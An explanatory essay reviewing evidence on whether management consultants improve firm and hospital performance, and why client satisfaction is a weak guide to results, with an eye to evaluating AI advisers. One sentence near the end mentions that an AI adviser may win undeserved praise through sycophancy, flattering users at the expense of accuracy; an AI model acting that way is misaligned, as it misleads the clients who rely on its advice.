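
An evaluator who had measured the Mexican programme by jobs after one year would have found no effect. In Colombia, according to customs records, firms in group consulting were four percentage points less likely to export than control firms in 2016–18, but ten points more likely by 2023–24. Neither difference is statistically significant on its own, but the change between them is suggestive (p = 0.10).

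A delay makes sense if better management takes time to produce new business. A maker of rubber parts in the Colombian trial said that its home market was crowded with cheap Chinese imports, and that the consulting helped it concentrate on parts for particular car models, where it could compete on quality. It could also sell these parts in Ecuador and Central America, where similar cars were on the road. The researchers interviewed this firm because it had grown and was exporting, so its story illustrates how consulting might work but not how often it does.

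Early measures can also be too favourable. In India, a count of the practices in use in 2011 overstated how many would remain six years later. Yet the estimated effect on looms per worker rose from about 11% in 2011 to 51% in 2017. With so few firms, that increase could be noise, but performance can improve while the number of practices falls, because plants may drop only the least useful ones.

Consultants advised many of the Colombian firms to focus on their core products instead of making every variety. By 2019–20, firms that had individual consulting were 36 percentage points less likely than control firms to have introduced a new product. A government that measured success by new products would have rated the consultants poorly, even though their advice may have been sound.

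Good long-run data are rare for practical reasons. Bruhn and colleagues attempted another survey in 2014, but too few firms replied. In India, the researchers delayed their return until they could use the same senior consultants, whom the owners knew. In Colombia, most of the long-run data came from mandatory government records. McKenzie adds that funding usually ends with the original project, and that journal editors may not want a paper that measures the same outcomes again.

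### From management practices to strategic choices

These trials provide good evidence that outside advisers can cause improvements that last for years, at least when the advisers help carry out the changes. It is less clear what the trials imply for the pump maker, which is deciding whether to build a plant abroad.

Most of the advice concerned routine management. A mill can try preventive maintenance in one part of the factory, then extend or drop it depending on whether breakdowns fall. The Indian consultants won over sceptical directors with small pilots of this kind. A firm has few chances to experiment cheaply with a foreign plant. Preventive maintenance is also a good idea in most factories, whereas the right foreign market depends on the firm. An adviser could therefore be excellent at spreading standard practices but have poor judgment about markets.

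Trials of export consulting are closer to the pump maker's question, and their results are less encouraging. *Bayesian Impact Evaluation With Informative Priors* (Iacovone, McKenzie and Meager, 2025) evaluated a Colombian export promotion programme for 200 firms. A standard analysis found no clear effects in 2019 and some negative ones in 2020, contrary to what academics, policymakers and firms had said beforehand that they expected. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of Improving Management Practices among Small and Medium Enterprises*, the consulting improved general management but not the practices specific to exporting. Exports were also slow to respond in the auto parts trial, so they may have needed more time here too.

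Argentina's national export promotion agency tried a more specialised approach, built around 20 "good exporting practices". González, Hallak and colleagues (2025), in *Helping Differentiated-Goods Producers Succeed in Exports Markets through Good Exporting Practices*, found no effect on average, but among a subset of firms they call properly selected, they found a large effect on whether firms exported at all. This result is useful if the adviser can recognise such firms in advance. But when researchers examine enough subsets, some will show large effects by chance, so a new trial should test the finding by enrolling only firms of this type.

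The consultants' hands-on help is another reason for caution. The pump maker's 30-page report is much closer to what the Indian control plants got than to what the treated plants got. The control plants adopted some of the recommendations, then abandoned most of those. The trial had no randomised group without recommendations, so it did not measure the value of recommendations alone. An AI adviser that stayed in touch with the managers for months might do better than a report, but it still could not do some of what a consultant on the factory floor can.

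Free consulting also attracts firms that would never pay $250,000 for it. These firms may gain more than paying clients would, if they are badly managed and don't realise how much consulting could help them, or less, if they rightly expect little from it. After the Indian trial, the treated firms hired more consultants than the control firms did, mostly local ones with practical advice on looms, fabrics or marketing. Bloom and colleagues take this as a sign that the owners had found the original help useful. It is some evidence of value, though owners can misjudge what caused their results.

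The firms in these trials also had a lot of room to improve. The Indian plants used a quarter of the standard practices at the start, and most of the Mexican owners had no formal management training. A large firm that already has good accounts and well-run factories would probably gain less from the same advice. Bijnens and colleagues estimate that productivity rose 3.6% in Belgian firms that chose and paid for consultants, far less than the 17% in the Indian mills. The two studies used different methods, so better initial management may explain only part of the difference.

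Competition could inflate the Colombian results in particular, because all 159 firms were in the same industry and those in group consulting may have won customers from the control firms. This is less of a concern because many of the new customers were in other countries. Trials of strategic advice are more exposed to the problem, because a firm that chooses a market well often succeeds at a rival's expense.

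## Business records of firms that hired consultants

Unlike the firms in the randomised trials, most clients of strategy consultancies are large, pay the full fee, and decide for themselves when to hire. Researchers can use tax returns and company accounts to track these clients afterwards, often for many years and at little cost. But because the clients chose to hire consultants, researchers have to estimate how they would have done without the advice by looking at firms that chose not to hire any.

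### Tracing consultants through Belgian tax returns

Each year, Belgian businesses must tell the tax authority how much they sold to each Belgian business customer. Bijnens and colleagues used these reports to find every client of ten large strategy consultancies from 2002 to 2023, then linked the clients to their annual accounts. They left out Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, which earn most of their revenue from audit and tax work, because an invoice from one of them might have nothing to do with strategy.

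Only 918 of about 287,000 firms ever hired one of the ten consultancies. The median client had about 90 full-time employees, compared with two or three at other firms. Clients tended to produce more per worker. Very profitable and very unprofitable firms were more likely to hire consultants than firms in the middle. In a year when it bought consulting, the median client spent about €328,000, or roughly 1% of its payroll. (The paper's introduction calls €328,000 the mean, but its chart of spending shows it is the median.) Over 70% of engagements ended within a year.

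To compare firms before and after they hired consultants, the researchers looked for the first year in which a firm spent at least €50,000 on the ten consultancies and at least three times its average over the previous three years. The pump maker's AI report would not have counted, since its €50,000 cost includes staff time. The researchers found 313 firms that met both conditions, with a median of 226 employees. Their consulting spending rose by about €638,000 on average in that first year and then fell quickly. A year later, fewer than 40% of them were still buying consulting.

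### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences compares the change at firms that hired consultants with the change over the same period at firms that did not. Suppose a client's value added per worker rises from €75,000 to €84,000 over five years, while a comparison firm's rises from €70,000 to €76,000. The estimated effect is

(84,000 − 75,000) − (76,000 − 70,000) = €3,000

Looking only at the client would credit the consultants with the whole €9,000, including €6,000 that a growing economy might have brought anyway. Comparing the two firms only at the end would credit the consultants with €8,000, including the €5,000 lead the client already had at the start.

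The €3,000 estimate is correct only if the client would have gained €6,000 without the consultants, as the comparison firm did, an assumption economists call parallel trends. It fails if, say, the client normally produces €78,000 per worker and hired the consultants after one bad year at €75,000. The €3,000 would then be an ordinary recovery. This pattern is called Ashenfelter's dip, after the economist Orley Ashenfelter, who noticed that people's earnings tend to fall just before they enter job training. The assumption also fails if a firm hires consultants because it is about to expand.

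To make the trends more alike, Bijnens and colleagues compared the clients with synthetic controls, which are weighted blends of other firms. For example, if clients had been growing at 3% a year, a blend of 75% of a firm growing at 2% and 25% of a firm growing at 6% would match them. After the clients hire consultants, the blend's results are used to estimate how the clients would have done without them. They computed the weights separately for each starting year and broad sector, so that each blend followed the clients' average path over the previous four years. The blend may start at a higher or lower level than the clients, because difference-in-differences subtracts any constant gap. The final comparison covered the 296 clients with records from four years before the jump in spending to four years after it.

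### Higher output per worker, but no clear gain in profit

Bijnens and colleagues also asked 70 academics and 37 current or former consultants to forecast the results. The table compares their average forecasts with the estimates for the year of the engagement and the four years after it.

| Outcome | Academics' forecast | Consultants' forecast | Estimate (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value added per worker | not asked | not asked | +3.6% (1.8) |
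| Revenue per worker | +3.5% | +10% | +5.8% (2.4) |
| Total factor productivity | +2.2% | +13% | +0.6% (1.3) |
| Revenue | +4.6% | +15% | +1.3% (3.6) |
| Employment | −1% | just under +1% | −2.4% (2.3) |
| Average wage | +0.5% | +2.4% | +2.7% (0.6) |
| Profit margin, percentage points | not asked | not asked | −0.7 (0.5) |

The gain of 3.6% in value added per worker is an average, and the effect grew over the five years. The average gain is only just statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 7.1%. As with significant results from small trials, the true effect may well be smaller. The researchers could use far fewer firms than the trials calculated earlier would need because they compared each firm with its own past.

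Total factor productivity measures output relative to all of a firm's inputs, including machinery and purchased services as well as labour. It barely changed on average. Output per worker can rise while total factor productivity stays flat if, for example, a firm cuts staff and buys more from outside. Clients did spend a larger share of their revenue on services other than consulting, though they used fewer temporary agency workers.

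Bijnens and colleagues think it more likely that the average hides gains at some firms. They split the clients in half by size, productivity or profitability, and each time the lower half gained more in output per worker. For the larger firms, the estimated effect on revenue was negative. Sorting the firms by their results four years before the engagement, rather than one, gave very similar estimates, which makes it less likely that the weaker firms were just recovering from a bad year.

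The results for profit are less encouraging. Margins dipped at first and then recovered, and the early dip may be mostly the consultants' bill. In the first year clients spent an extra 3.4% of payroll on consulting. The median figures suggest that payroll was about 16% of revenue, so the fee would take about half a percentage point off the margin. There is no sign in the study that the consulting paid for itself within five years, though the confidence interval, from about −1.7 to +0.3 percentage points, includes a small gain. Bijnens and colleagues decided against calculating a return on investment, partly because of selection and the limited time horizon.

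Workers seem to have done better than owners. Average wages rose 2.7%, and labour's share of value added did not fall. The researchers therefore see no evidence that consultants mainly help managers and owners take income from workers, a view that 45% of the academics and 10% of the consultants had endorsed.

But a higher average wage doesn't prove that anyone got a raise. Suppose the pump maker pays 360 workers €50,000 each and 40 workers €30,000 each. If it dismisses 20 of the lower-paid workers, its average wage rises by about 2% although nobody earns more. Bijnens and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and they found a small increase in dismissals. The wage data also omit most executives, because large Belgian firms usually pay them through separate management companies. If consultants helped executives take more from the owners, the extra pay could appear in the accounts as purchased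 services and lower profit rather than as wages.

The consultants' forecasts for revenue and total factor productivity were far too high, well outside the confidence intervals. The consultants were more accurate than the academics about wages and dismissals. Both groups' forecasts for revenue per worker are compatible with the data, although one is nearly three times the other.

### What the Belgian comparison leaves open

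Researchers who use difference-in-differences usually check whether the two groups had parallel trends before the treatment. Bijnens and colleagues could not run this check, because they had chosen the weights to make the earlier trends match. A good match shows that the weighting worked, but the two groups might still have diverged later without any consulting. When they left some of the earlier years out of the matching, they found signs of selection in some measures. They therefore describe their estimates as a mixture of the effect of consulting and changes that were already under way at firms that hire consultants.

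Consultancies may also select their clients. One consultant in the survey said that firms like theirs prefer stable, successful clients that can pay well and will make good case studies. If so, some clients would have done well without the advice.

The comparison also leaves out firms that closed within four years. This could hide a benefit, since survival accounted for part of the estimated gain from group consulting in the Colombian trial, or hide harm, if bad advice drove some clients out of business. A cruder analysis suggested that clients were more likely to survive, but Bijnens and colleagues warn that this result probably reflects selection too.

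The estimate compares firms that hired at least one of the ten consultancies with firms that had never hired any of them, but some of those comparison firms may have hired other consultants, such as Deloitte or a small local adviser.

### Consultants in hospitals

Evidence from hospitals is less favourable to consultants. *The impact of management consultants on public service efficiency* (Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues, 2019) covers 120 to 128 acute hospital trusts a year from 2009/10 to 2012/13. These trusts are the public bodies that run general hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS). The study's main measure is an index of each trust's unit costs relative to the national average for the same mix of treatments, so a score of 110 means costs are 10% above average.

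The researchers adjusted for factors including each trust's size, teaching status, local prices and earlier efficiency. They found that each extra £100,000 spent on consultants was associated with an increase of about 0.1 points on the index and about £880 in extra total costs. The average trust spent £1.2 million a year on consultants, so its extra costs would be about £10,600 a year on top of the fees.

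These two results are inconsistent. The trusts spent about £39 billion in 2012/13, or roughly £325 million each, so a 0.1% rise in a trust's costs would be about £325,000, not £880. The £880 may be an amount per bed, because the second measure divides total spending by the number of beds. For a trust with 750 beds, that would come to £660,000. The direction of the relationship is therefore more informative than the published amounts.

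The result could still reflect selection, since a trust in trouble has more reason to hire consultants. The British consultancies' trade body made this point in a reply printed with Sturdy and Kirkpatrick's *Management consultants in healthcare do more harm than good*. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had already tested for this and found that the previous year's consulting spending also predicted higher costs, while inefficiency did not significantly predict consulting spending. These tests make it less likely that past inefficiency explains the result, but they can't rule out that managers hired consultants because they expected problems.

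Kirkpatrick and colleagues also argue that other explanations are unlikely because their model accounts for almost all of the variation in the index. But the model includes the previous year's score. If a trust's costs change slowly, last year's score will predict this year's very well, even if the model omits an important cause of the change from one year to the next.

The researchers found no significant link between consulting and patients' ratings of their experience, one measure of whether the higher costs bought better care. However, according to the University of Bristol's *Management consultancy and inefficiency in the NHS*, a third of the trusts in the top quarter for consulting spending became moderately more efficient.

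The team has since studied repeat hiring in *The management consultancy effect* (2021). It has also studied alternatives to outside consultants, and in 2026 it produced the first national study of the NHS's internal consultancy teams. The University of Bristol's *Improving NHS efficiency through internal management consultancy* gives the team's current view that external consultancy is mostly inefficient but can be valuable in specific circumstances. A University of York project page adds that NHS organisations are more efficient when they combine outside consultants with stronger management of their own.

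An American study followed hospitals for longer, and its design was closer to the Belgian one. Bruch, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared 306 nonprofit hospitals that first hired management consultants between 2010 and 2022 with 513 matched hospitals that did not (*Changes in Nonprofit Hospitals' Finances, Operations, and Quality of Care*). They used "stacked" difference-in-differences (Angry Bear, *Do management consultants save non-profit hospitals money?*, 2026). This method lines up hospitals by the year they hired consultants, so the first year of a hospital that started in 2012 is grouped with the first year of one that started in 2018.

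The hospitals spent an average of $15.7 million each on consultants. Fierce Healthcare's *For nonprofit hospitals, pricey management consultants haven't yielded better performances* lists 23 outcomes, from operating margins to deaths after heart attacks, and only two changed. Average worker pay fell slightly, and more stroke patients returned to hospital within 30 days. With 23 outcomes, chance would produce about one significant result at the 5% level, so neither change is strong evidence of harm. Bruch, the first author, told UChicago Medicine that consultants may not bring the efficiencies they promise or the harms critics fear.

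The advice may have had value even though no change was visible. A hospital with $300 million in annual revenue would recover $15.7 million over five years if its margin rose by about one percentage point, and ordinary fluctuations could easily hide a rise that small. The tax filings that the researchers used list only each hospital's five largest outside contracts, so some of the comparison hospitals may also have hired consultants, which would shrink any measured effect, good or bad. Bruch and colleagues also suggest that consultants may mostly have recommended what hospitals would have done anyway, in which case the hospitals lost the fee.

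### A budget cut in postwar Italy

The ideal comparison group would be firms that wanted advice but did not get it, for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Bijnens and colleagues mention firms turned down because the consultancy already works for a competitor. Half of the consultants in their survey gave conflicts of interest as a reason for declining clients, but no systematic records of such refusals are available.

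A US aid programme in 1950s Italy produced a similar comparison by accident. Economists call this a natural experiment, in which outside events rather than a researcher determine who receives the treatment. As part of the Marshall Plan, the US organised trips for Italian managers to learn from American firms. It also offered subsidised loans for modern American machines, according to Microeconomic Insights' *How management practices drive firms' performance in the long run*. According to the online appendix to the main study, 6,065 firms in five pilot regions were eligible. An unexpected budget cut then reduced the number that could take part.

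*The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (Giorcelli, 2019) compared firms that took part with firms that lost their chance because of the cut. Firms that sent managers to the US performed better for at least 15 years after the programme. Firms that received machines also improved, but their gains levelled off. The managers' training and the new machines worked better together than separately. Like most of the advice in the randomised trials, the training covered general methods rather than any one firm's strategy.

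This design deals with the most obvious kind of selection, because the excluded firms had also been in line for help. It still requires that the cut didn't happen to spare firms or places that were about to grow faster. Giorcelli later reported in *Closing the Productivity Gap with the US* (2023) that the Italian participants grew 7.8% faster on average than the American firms in the programme over the ten years after it began. That comparison is much weaker evidence of the training's effect, because Italian industry was catching up after the war anyway.

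### Why the results differ

Neither the Belgian nor the American study found a clear improvement in profit margins, so their results are closer than they first appear. The favourable Belgian result concerns output per worker, which can rise because a firm charges more or sells a better product. The English cost index can't capture such gains, and better care that costs more would look like inefficiency.

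The Belgian and American studies compared a new consulting engagement with none. All but five of the English trusts bought some consulting, so the English study mostly compared trusts that spent more with trusts that spent less. The two comparisons could give different results, because a trust might gain a lot from its first £200,000 of advice and waste the next million.

Timing may matter too. In their English study, Kirkpatrick and colleagues had four years of data and tested for effects in the year of the consulting and the year after. The Belgian gains grew over five years, and in the Colombian trial the effect on exports took even longer to appear. If consulting disrupts an organisation before it helps, the English study would have measured mainly the disruption.

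The results could differ because different kinds of organizations hired consultants, even if the advice were equally good everywhere. Belgian firms were more likely to hire consultants after several years of growth, while the American hospitals that hired them had lower operating margins than their peers. Matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure. Any that remain would tend to make consultants look better in Belgium and could make them look worse in American hospitals.

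None of these studies records whether the clients followed the advice. Hospitals may find it harder than firms to close a service or move staff, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that the NHS employs relatively few managers. Part of the gap could therefore come from poor implementation or from advice that was poorly suited to hospitals, and invoices and accounts don't show which.

Both the business records and the trials suggest that weaker firms have more to gain. The Belgian effects were largest at less productive firms, and the effects in India and Mexico were larger still. The Belgian and Italian records and the Indian trial also suggest that a short period of help can have effects that last for years.

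An evaluator could apply the same methods to AI advisers, but invoices would be less informative. A payment to one of the ten Belgian consultancies probably bought advice for senior managers, while a payment to an AI vendor might cover coding, customer service or software that nobody uses. If most firms adopt AI within a few years, there will also be few left for comparison. A vendor that turned some applicants away for lack of capacity could provide a comparison like the Italian one, as long as it did not favour the most promising firms.

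## Why client satisfaction is a poor guide to results

The easiest way to evaluate an adviser is to ask the client. Client satisfaction, the client's own rating of the adviser or the engagement, can be measured within days and without a comparison group. If the pump maker's managers rate their AI adviser nine out of ten a week after it delivers the report, the vendor can publish that score almost five years before anyone knows how the foreign plant has done.

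### How clients and consultants judge an engagement

*A Multidimensional Model of Client Success When Engaging External Consultants* (Gable, 1996) covers 85 projects in which businesses hired a consultant to help them choose a computer system. It divides the client's judgment into three parts: the consultant's recommendations, what the client learned, and how well the consultant did the job. According to a follow-up on the same data, *The alignment of client and consultant views* (Gable, 2000), each part has a fairly factual measure and a satisfaction rating. For the recommendations, Gable asked whether the client had accepted them and, separately, whether the client was satisfied with them. The two can differ, because a client may feel obliged to follow advice it has already paid for.

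Gable deliberately left results out of the model. A firm can install a well-chosen system badly, so he wanted to assess the consultant before implementation began. That is sensible if the client is deciding whether to go ahead, but a high score covers only the first two of the four steps from recommendation to result.

Clients also rated the project's overall success. The table shows how closely that rating correlated with each part of the model among the 67 clients with usable answers. A correlation of 1 means two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

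| What the client reported | Correlation with the client's rating of overall success |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the recommendations | 0.65 |
| Satisfaction with its own understanding | 0.63 |
| Satisfaction with the consultant's performance | 0.61 |
| Improvement in its own understanding | 0.31 |
| Acceptance of the recommendations | 0.28 |
| Whether time and cost were reasonable in the circumstances | 0.19 |
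| Time and cost against the original estimate | 0.18 |

The overall verdict follows the three satisfaction ratings far more closely than the other four. Satisfaction may reflect something important that the more factual questions don't measure, or the halo effect may make the three ratings move together.

Consultants answered some of the same questions, and their satisfaction with the recommendations had almost no correlation with their clients' (0.01). At least 60 projects had answers from both sides, enough to rule out a strong correlation but not a weak one. Gable suggests that the two sides have different biases, which may partly cancel out if an evaluator averages their scores. The average correlated better with overall success, but the clients and consultants had rated overall success themselves, so this can't show that the average is more accurate.

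Clients can judge results against formal targets instead of impressions, but not every engagement has such targets. Among the consultants surveyed by Bijnens and colleagues, 41% said clients commonly hire them to reduce costs, and 39% named cost reduction as a measure of success. Growth strategy was a common reason for hiring according to 56%, but only 26% named revenue growth as a measure. The comparison is rough because the questions were different and the sample is tiny. Still, it would make sense if clients measured savings more often than growth, because savings appear sooner and are easier to attribute to the consultant.

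Without a target, the client's opinion is often the only evidence available, and it depends heavily on the question asked. Source Global Research's *Is Belgian VAT the unlikely key to unlocking the value of consulting?* reports that about 80% of clients rate the quality of consultants' work as high or very high, but only about half say consultants create at least twice as much value as they charge in fees. When Source Global Research asked clients about one specific project they had worked on, 93% said it had brought long-term, positive change.

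Nearly every adviser passes the last of these tests, so it doesn't help much in choosing between them. The high pass rate is also hard to reconcile with the business records, which show no clear gain in profit margins after Belgian firms or American hospitals hired consultants. The clients could still be right if the changes they had in mind were real but were too small to cover the fee or didn't affect margins.

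### Asking clients what would have happened otherwise

An evaluator could instead ask clients how they would have done without the advice. If their answers were accurate, the evaluator wouldn't need a control group. Subtracting each answer from the client's actual result would give the value of the advice to that client, which even a randomised trial can't provide.

In *Can business owners form accurate counterfactuals?*, McKenzie (2016) tested this idea on entrants to a business plan competition in Nigeria. The organisers gave some prizes to the best plans, then drew 729 more winners by lottery from 1,841 semi-finalists. Winners received about $50,000 on average. Because the draw was random, the results of the lottery winners and of the semi-finalists who lost the draw show roughly how each group would have done in the other's place.

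The prize had large effects. According to McKenzie (2017), in *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship*, these were the differences between lottery winners and losers three years after they applied:

| | Applicants with a new business idea | Applicants with an existing business |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of winning on the chance of operating a business | +37 percentage points | +20 percentage points |
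| Effect of winning on the chance of having ten or more workers | +23 percentage points | +21 percentage points |
| Losers with ten or more workers | 11% | 17% |

McKenzie then asked winners to imagine that they had lost, and losers to imagine that they had won. They estimated the chance that they would be running a business, and the number of employees and monthly sales it would have. In the survey data that McKenzie (2015) published, 872 winners estimated how many employees they would have had without the prize. Their answers ran from zero to 3,200, in a country where 99.6% of firms have fewer than ten workers. (The 3,200 may be a typing error.)

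Both groups exaggerated the effect of the prize. According to McKenzie in the World Bank's *What's New in Measuring Subjective Expectations?*, winners thought that without it they would be doing worse than the losers actually were, and losers thought that with it they would be doing much better than the winners actually were. Suppose that winners average nine employees and losers five, so the true effect is four. If winners believe they would have had only three employees without the prize, an evaluation based on their answers would estimate an effect of six, which is 50% too high.

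The answers also didn't show which groups of participants had gained most. This is a more serious problem than constant exaggeration for anyone using client surveys to choose between two advisers. If every client exaggerated by the same amount, an evaluator could still rank advisers or types of client correctly.

The losers did judge fairly well how winning would have affected their chance of running a business. McKenzie cautions that this effect was close to its maximum. If nearly all winners run a business, any loser who guesses near 100% will be about right. But Jakiela and her colleagues, who tested cash grants and training for young people in Africa, found that participants had remarkably accurate beliefs about how the programmes affected their choice of occupation. People may be better at judging whether a programme changed what they do than how much it changed the size of their business.

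The Nigerian prize was money, so it is unclear how well the result carries over to advice. A large firm with good accounts and professional managers might make better estimates than a young entrepreneur. But an owner who buys a machine with a grant knows that the grant paid for it. The pump maker's managers would have to remember what they were inclined to do before they read a persuasive report, and then guess how that would have turned out.

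### Advice that feels helpful

People can misjudge advice even when they see their results within minutes. Levari, Gilbert and Wilson showed this in experiments described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don't Always Give Better Advice* (2022). First, 100 people played a game of making as many words as possible from a board of letters in 60 seconds, then wrote advice for future players. Another 2,085 people played the game, some with advice from a randomly chosen adviser and some without.

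The advice helped, but the best players' advice helped no more than anyone else's. Recipients still thought the best players' advice had helped them more, even though they knew nothing about who had written it. An experiment with darts gave similar results.

To find out why, two assistants scored the advice for seven properties, including how authoritative, articulate and easy to act on it was. The best players had made more suggestions, and the number of suggestions was the only property that consistently predicted how helpful people thought the advice was and how much they thought they had improved. It was unrelated to how much the advice actually helped.

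The recipients could see their own scores, so lack of feedback doesn't explain the error. But they couldn't see how they would have scored with different advice. They would probably have improved with practice anyway, and it was easy to credit the advice with some of that improvement.

The British Psychological Society notes that the experiments covered only the short term, and that people with more time to absorb a long list of suggestions might have benefited from it. A company has months to work through a report. The finding is still a warning about AI advisers, which can easily add another ten suggestions to a report.

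### Clients who come back

Organisations can return to an adviser for years without measurable benefit, so repeat business does not by itself show that the advice worked. Consultancies and software vendors both advertise it, and it looks like stronger evidence than a rating because the client is spending its own money.

PolicyBristol's *A consultancy habit?* (2021) summarises a study of 120 English hospital trusts over four years, published as *The management consultancy effect*. Trusts that had used consultants heavily tended to do so again, even though their efficiency had not generally improved. A shortage of managers doesn't explain this, because the heaviest users had relatively more managers. They were not the worst-performing trusts either. A minority did become more efficient.

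The researchers call the pattern demand inflation, meaning that using consultants leads an organisation to want more of them. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence of repeat hiring. A trust with a three-year building project will pay consultants in all three years because of the project, and one with an unusually ambitious chief executive may hire them every year. Spending in one year would predict spending in the next even if consultants did nothing to encourage it. The size of the harm is also uncertain. The briefing puts the loss of efficiency at 3.5% to 8%, depending on the measure. For an average trust, 3.5% of costs would be over £11 million a year, about a thousand times the team's earlier figure of £10,600.

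American hospitals also seem to have returned to consultants. According to The NonProfit Times' *Nonprofit Hospitals See Little Benefit from Management Consultants* (2026), they often signed several contracts, at an average of $6.2 million each. The average hospital spent $15.7 million, which works out to two or three contracts. Fierce Healthcare reports that nearly two-thirds of the 108 contracts whose purpose the researchers could identify aimed to improve finances. Yet the hospitals' finances showed no clear change.

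A hospital may have good reasons to rehire its consultants that don't show up in these figures. In the Smith School of Business' *The Consultant Conundrum for Hospital Leaders*, Vedat Verter, a professor of management analytics, gives the example of consultants who talk a hospital out of an expensive merger. The hospital might save millions, but no measure of its performance would improve. Its managers would know they had avoided the merger and could reasonably be satisfied, but they wouldn't know whether it would have failed or whether their own board would have rejected it anyway.

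### Ratings in training, teaching and medicine

Researchers have studied how satisfaction relates to results much more often in other services than in consulting. Workplace training is probably the closest comparison, since it also tries to change what people do at work. *A Meta-Analysis of the Relations Among Training Criteria* (Alliger, Tannenbaum and colleagues, 1997) pooled studies that measured both trainees' reactions and their later performance on the job. Trainees' enjoyment of the course had a correlation of only 0.07 with performance, and their ratings of its usefulness had a correlation of 0.18.

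A formula turns these correlations into something easier to picture. If two measures follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, and an evaluator picks two cases at random, the chance that the one with the higher rating also has the better result is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

This is 52% for r = 0.07 and 56% for r = 0.18, compared with 50% for a coin toss. These figures apply to individual ratings. An average over hundreds of trainees would contain less random error and might be a better guide to the quality of a course.

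People may judge a programme by whether their situation improved afterwards, even if the programme didn't cause the improvement. *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2020) compared participants' opinions of a large American job training programme with its effects in a randomised trial. The two were at most weakly related. The opinions did follow simpler signs of success, such as whether the person's employment had improved since before the programme. A firm would make the same mistake if it credited its adviser with everything that went well after it received the advice.

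Large university courses often have several teachers whose students all sit the same exam, so researchers can compare each teacher's average rating with the students' average exam results. A 1981 review of such courses found a correlation of 0.43 between the two. *Meta-Analysis of Faculty's Teaching Effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017) reanalysed this literature and found that the high correlations came mostly from small studies, and that with better data the relationship nearly disappeared.

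Good ratings may even go with worse long-term results. The US Air Force Academy randomly assigns students to teachers in core courses. Carrell and West (2010) used this in *Does Professor Quality Matter?* to measure how much each teacher raised results in the current course and in later courses that built on it. Teachers whose students did well in the current course got better ratings. But students of better-rated teachers tended to do worse in the later courses, possibly because some teachers focused on the exam at the expense of deeper understanding.

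This is good evidence that a rating can reflect the early result and miss the later one. It is less clear that the same would happen in consulting. Students have an obvious short-term goal, a high grade, and teachers can help them reach it in ways that do little for later learning. Advisers have a similar opportunity if clients judge them on quick savings, but much strategic advice has no early result.

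The medical evidence is more mixed. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) followed a national sample of American adults. After adjustment for health and other factors, mortality was 26% higher in the most satisfied quarter of patients than in the least satisfied quarter. The most satisfied patients also spent more on care. Satisfaction itself is unlikely to have caused the extra deaths. Seriously ill patients may see more of their doctors and think better of them, and the adjustment may not have fully accounted for this. Or doctors may please patients by agreeing to tests and drugs they don't need.

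By contrast, *A Systematic Review of Evidence on the Links Between Patient Experience and Clinical Safety and Effectiveness* (Doyle, Lennox and Bell, 2013) covered 55 studies and found that better patient experience usually went with safer and more effective care. Many of these studies asked patients about specific things they could observe directly, such as whether the staff explained their medicines. Clients can likewise say whether an adviser asked how old their cost figures were, but they are much less able to judge whether the adviser chose the right country.

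### Why satisfied clients can be wrong

Clients can't see how they would have done without the advice, which is probably the main reason for the errors in the Nigerian and word-game experiments. Clients may also rate an adviser too early. When the advice is delivered, they can judge the document and the working relationship but not the results, because the market hasn't responded yet. Waiting for the results would help only partly, because outcome bias would lead clients to rate lucky advisers more highly.

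Some clients also have a reason to say the advice was good. A manager who spent €400,000 on a consultancy and calls its work useless is admitting to an expensive mistake. The University of Bristol's *Improving management consultancy use in the NHS* says that clients and consultants both want to protect their reputations, so they sometimes hide failed projects. The person answering the survey may also have gained personally from the project. Source Global Research gives the example of kudos within the firm, which can lead a manager to rate a project highly even if the firm gained nothing.

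Managers' need to justify their decisions could distort a comparison between human and AI advisers. A manager has less to justify after spending €50,000 on an AI report than after spending €400,000 on consultants, so the consultants might get the better rating for identical advice. But the bias could favor the AI if the manager had staked their reputation on bringing AI into the firm. An AI adviser may also receive undeserved praise through sycophancy, by agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy.

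Competition would normally punish an adviser for poor advice. It works well for restaurants, where customers know soon after eating whether they want to return. It works less well for what economists call credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. Car repairs are a common example, since a driver whose car now runs well may not know whether it needed the new part. Strategic advice is an extreme case, since even the final results don't show what would have happened without it.

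When buyers can't judge quality, they tend to rely on reputation. In *What Prevents More Small Firms from Using Professional Business Services?* (2021), Anderson and McKenzie studied the market for services such as accounting and marketing in Nigeria. They found that most small firms had not heard of most providers, and that providers got their customers largely through word of mouth. They then gave some firms information about providers and ratings of their quality. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, neither made firms significantly more likely to hire a provider in the next six months, so a lack of ratings was probably not the main thing keeping them from hiring. Word of mouth also can't correct errors that most clients share, because if satisfied clients overestimate what an adviser did for them, they will pass the overestimate on.

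### Where satisfaction is informative

The most favourable evidence comes from product design. Palm (2011), in *Understanding Success and Failure in Outsourced Product Development*, studied consultancies that design products for other companies to make and sell, and found that client satisfaction correlated highly with most measures of success. He also assessed 134 projects and found that the products reached the market and succeeded there at rates that compared well with published figures for in-house development.

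Palm's measures covered business impact, the quality of the design, efficiency and the working relationship. He collected them mainly through questionnaires to clients and consultants, so the high correlations are largely between survey answers. Such answers can correlate even when the things they measure don't. Suppose a client's satisfaction score is its true satisfaction plus a general impression of the project, and its business impact score is the true impact plus the same general impression. If the three components are independent and have equal variance, the two scores will correlate at 0.5.

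Some of the answers are harder to dismiss, because a client can hardly be wrong about whether its product went on sale. Design clients also see results sooner than strategy clients and can more easily connect them to the consultant's work, so satisfaction could be a decent guide in product design even if it is a poor one in strategy.

Palm also found that most measures of success depended little on when he asked. This counts against the idea that early ratings are the main problem, at least in design, though it could also mean that clients form an opinion early and stick to it. The answers depended strongly on the respondent's seniority and on how much anonymity Palm offered, so two advisers with identical projects could get different scores if one surveyed directors by name and the other junior staff anonymously.

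An evaluator should also adjust for the type of project. Palm could predict 36% of the variation in satisfaction from facts known before each project began, so an adviser could raise its average rating considerably by accepting only the kinds of project that usually please clients. Some of those projects may also be more likely to succeed, but the adviser would deserve no credit for that.

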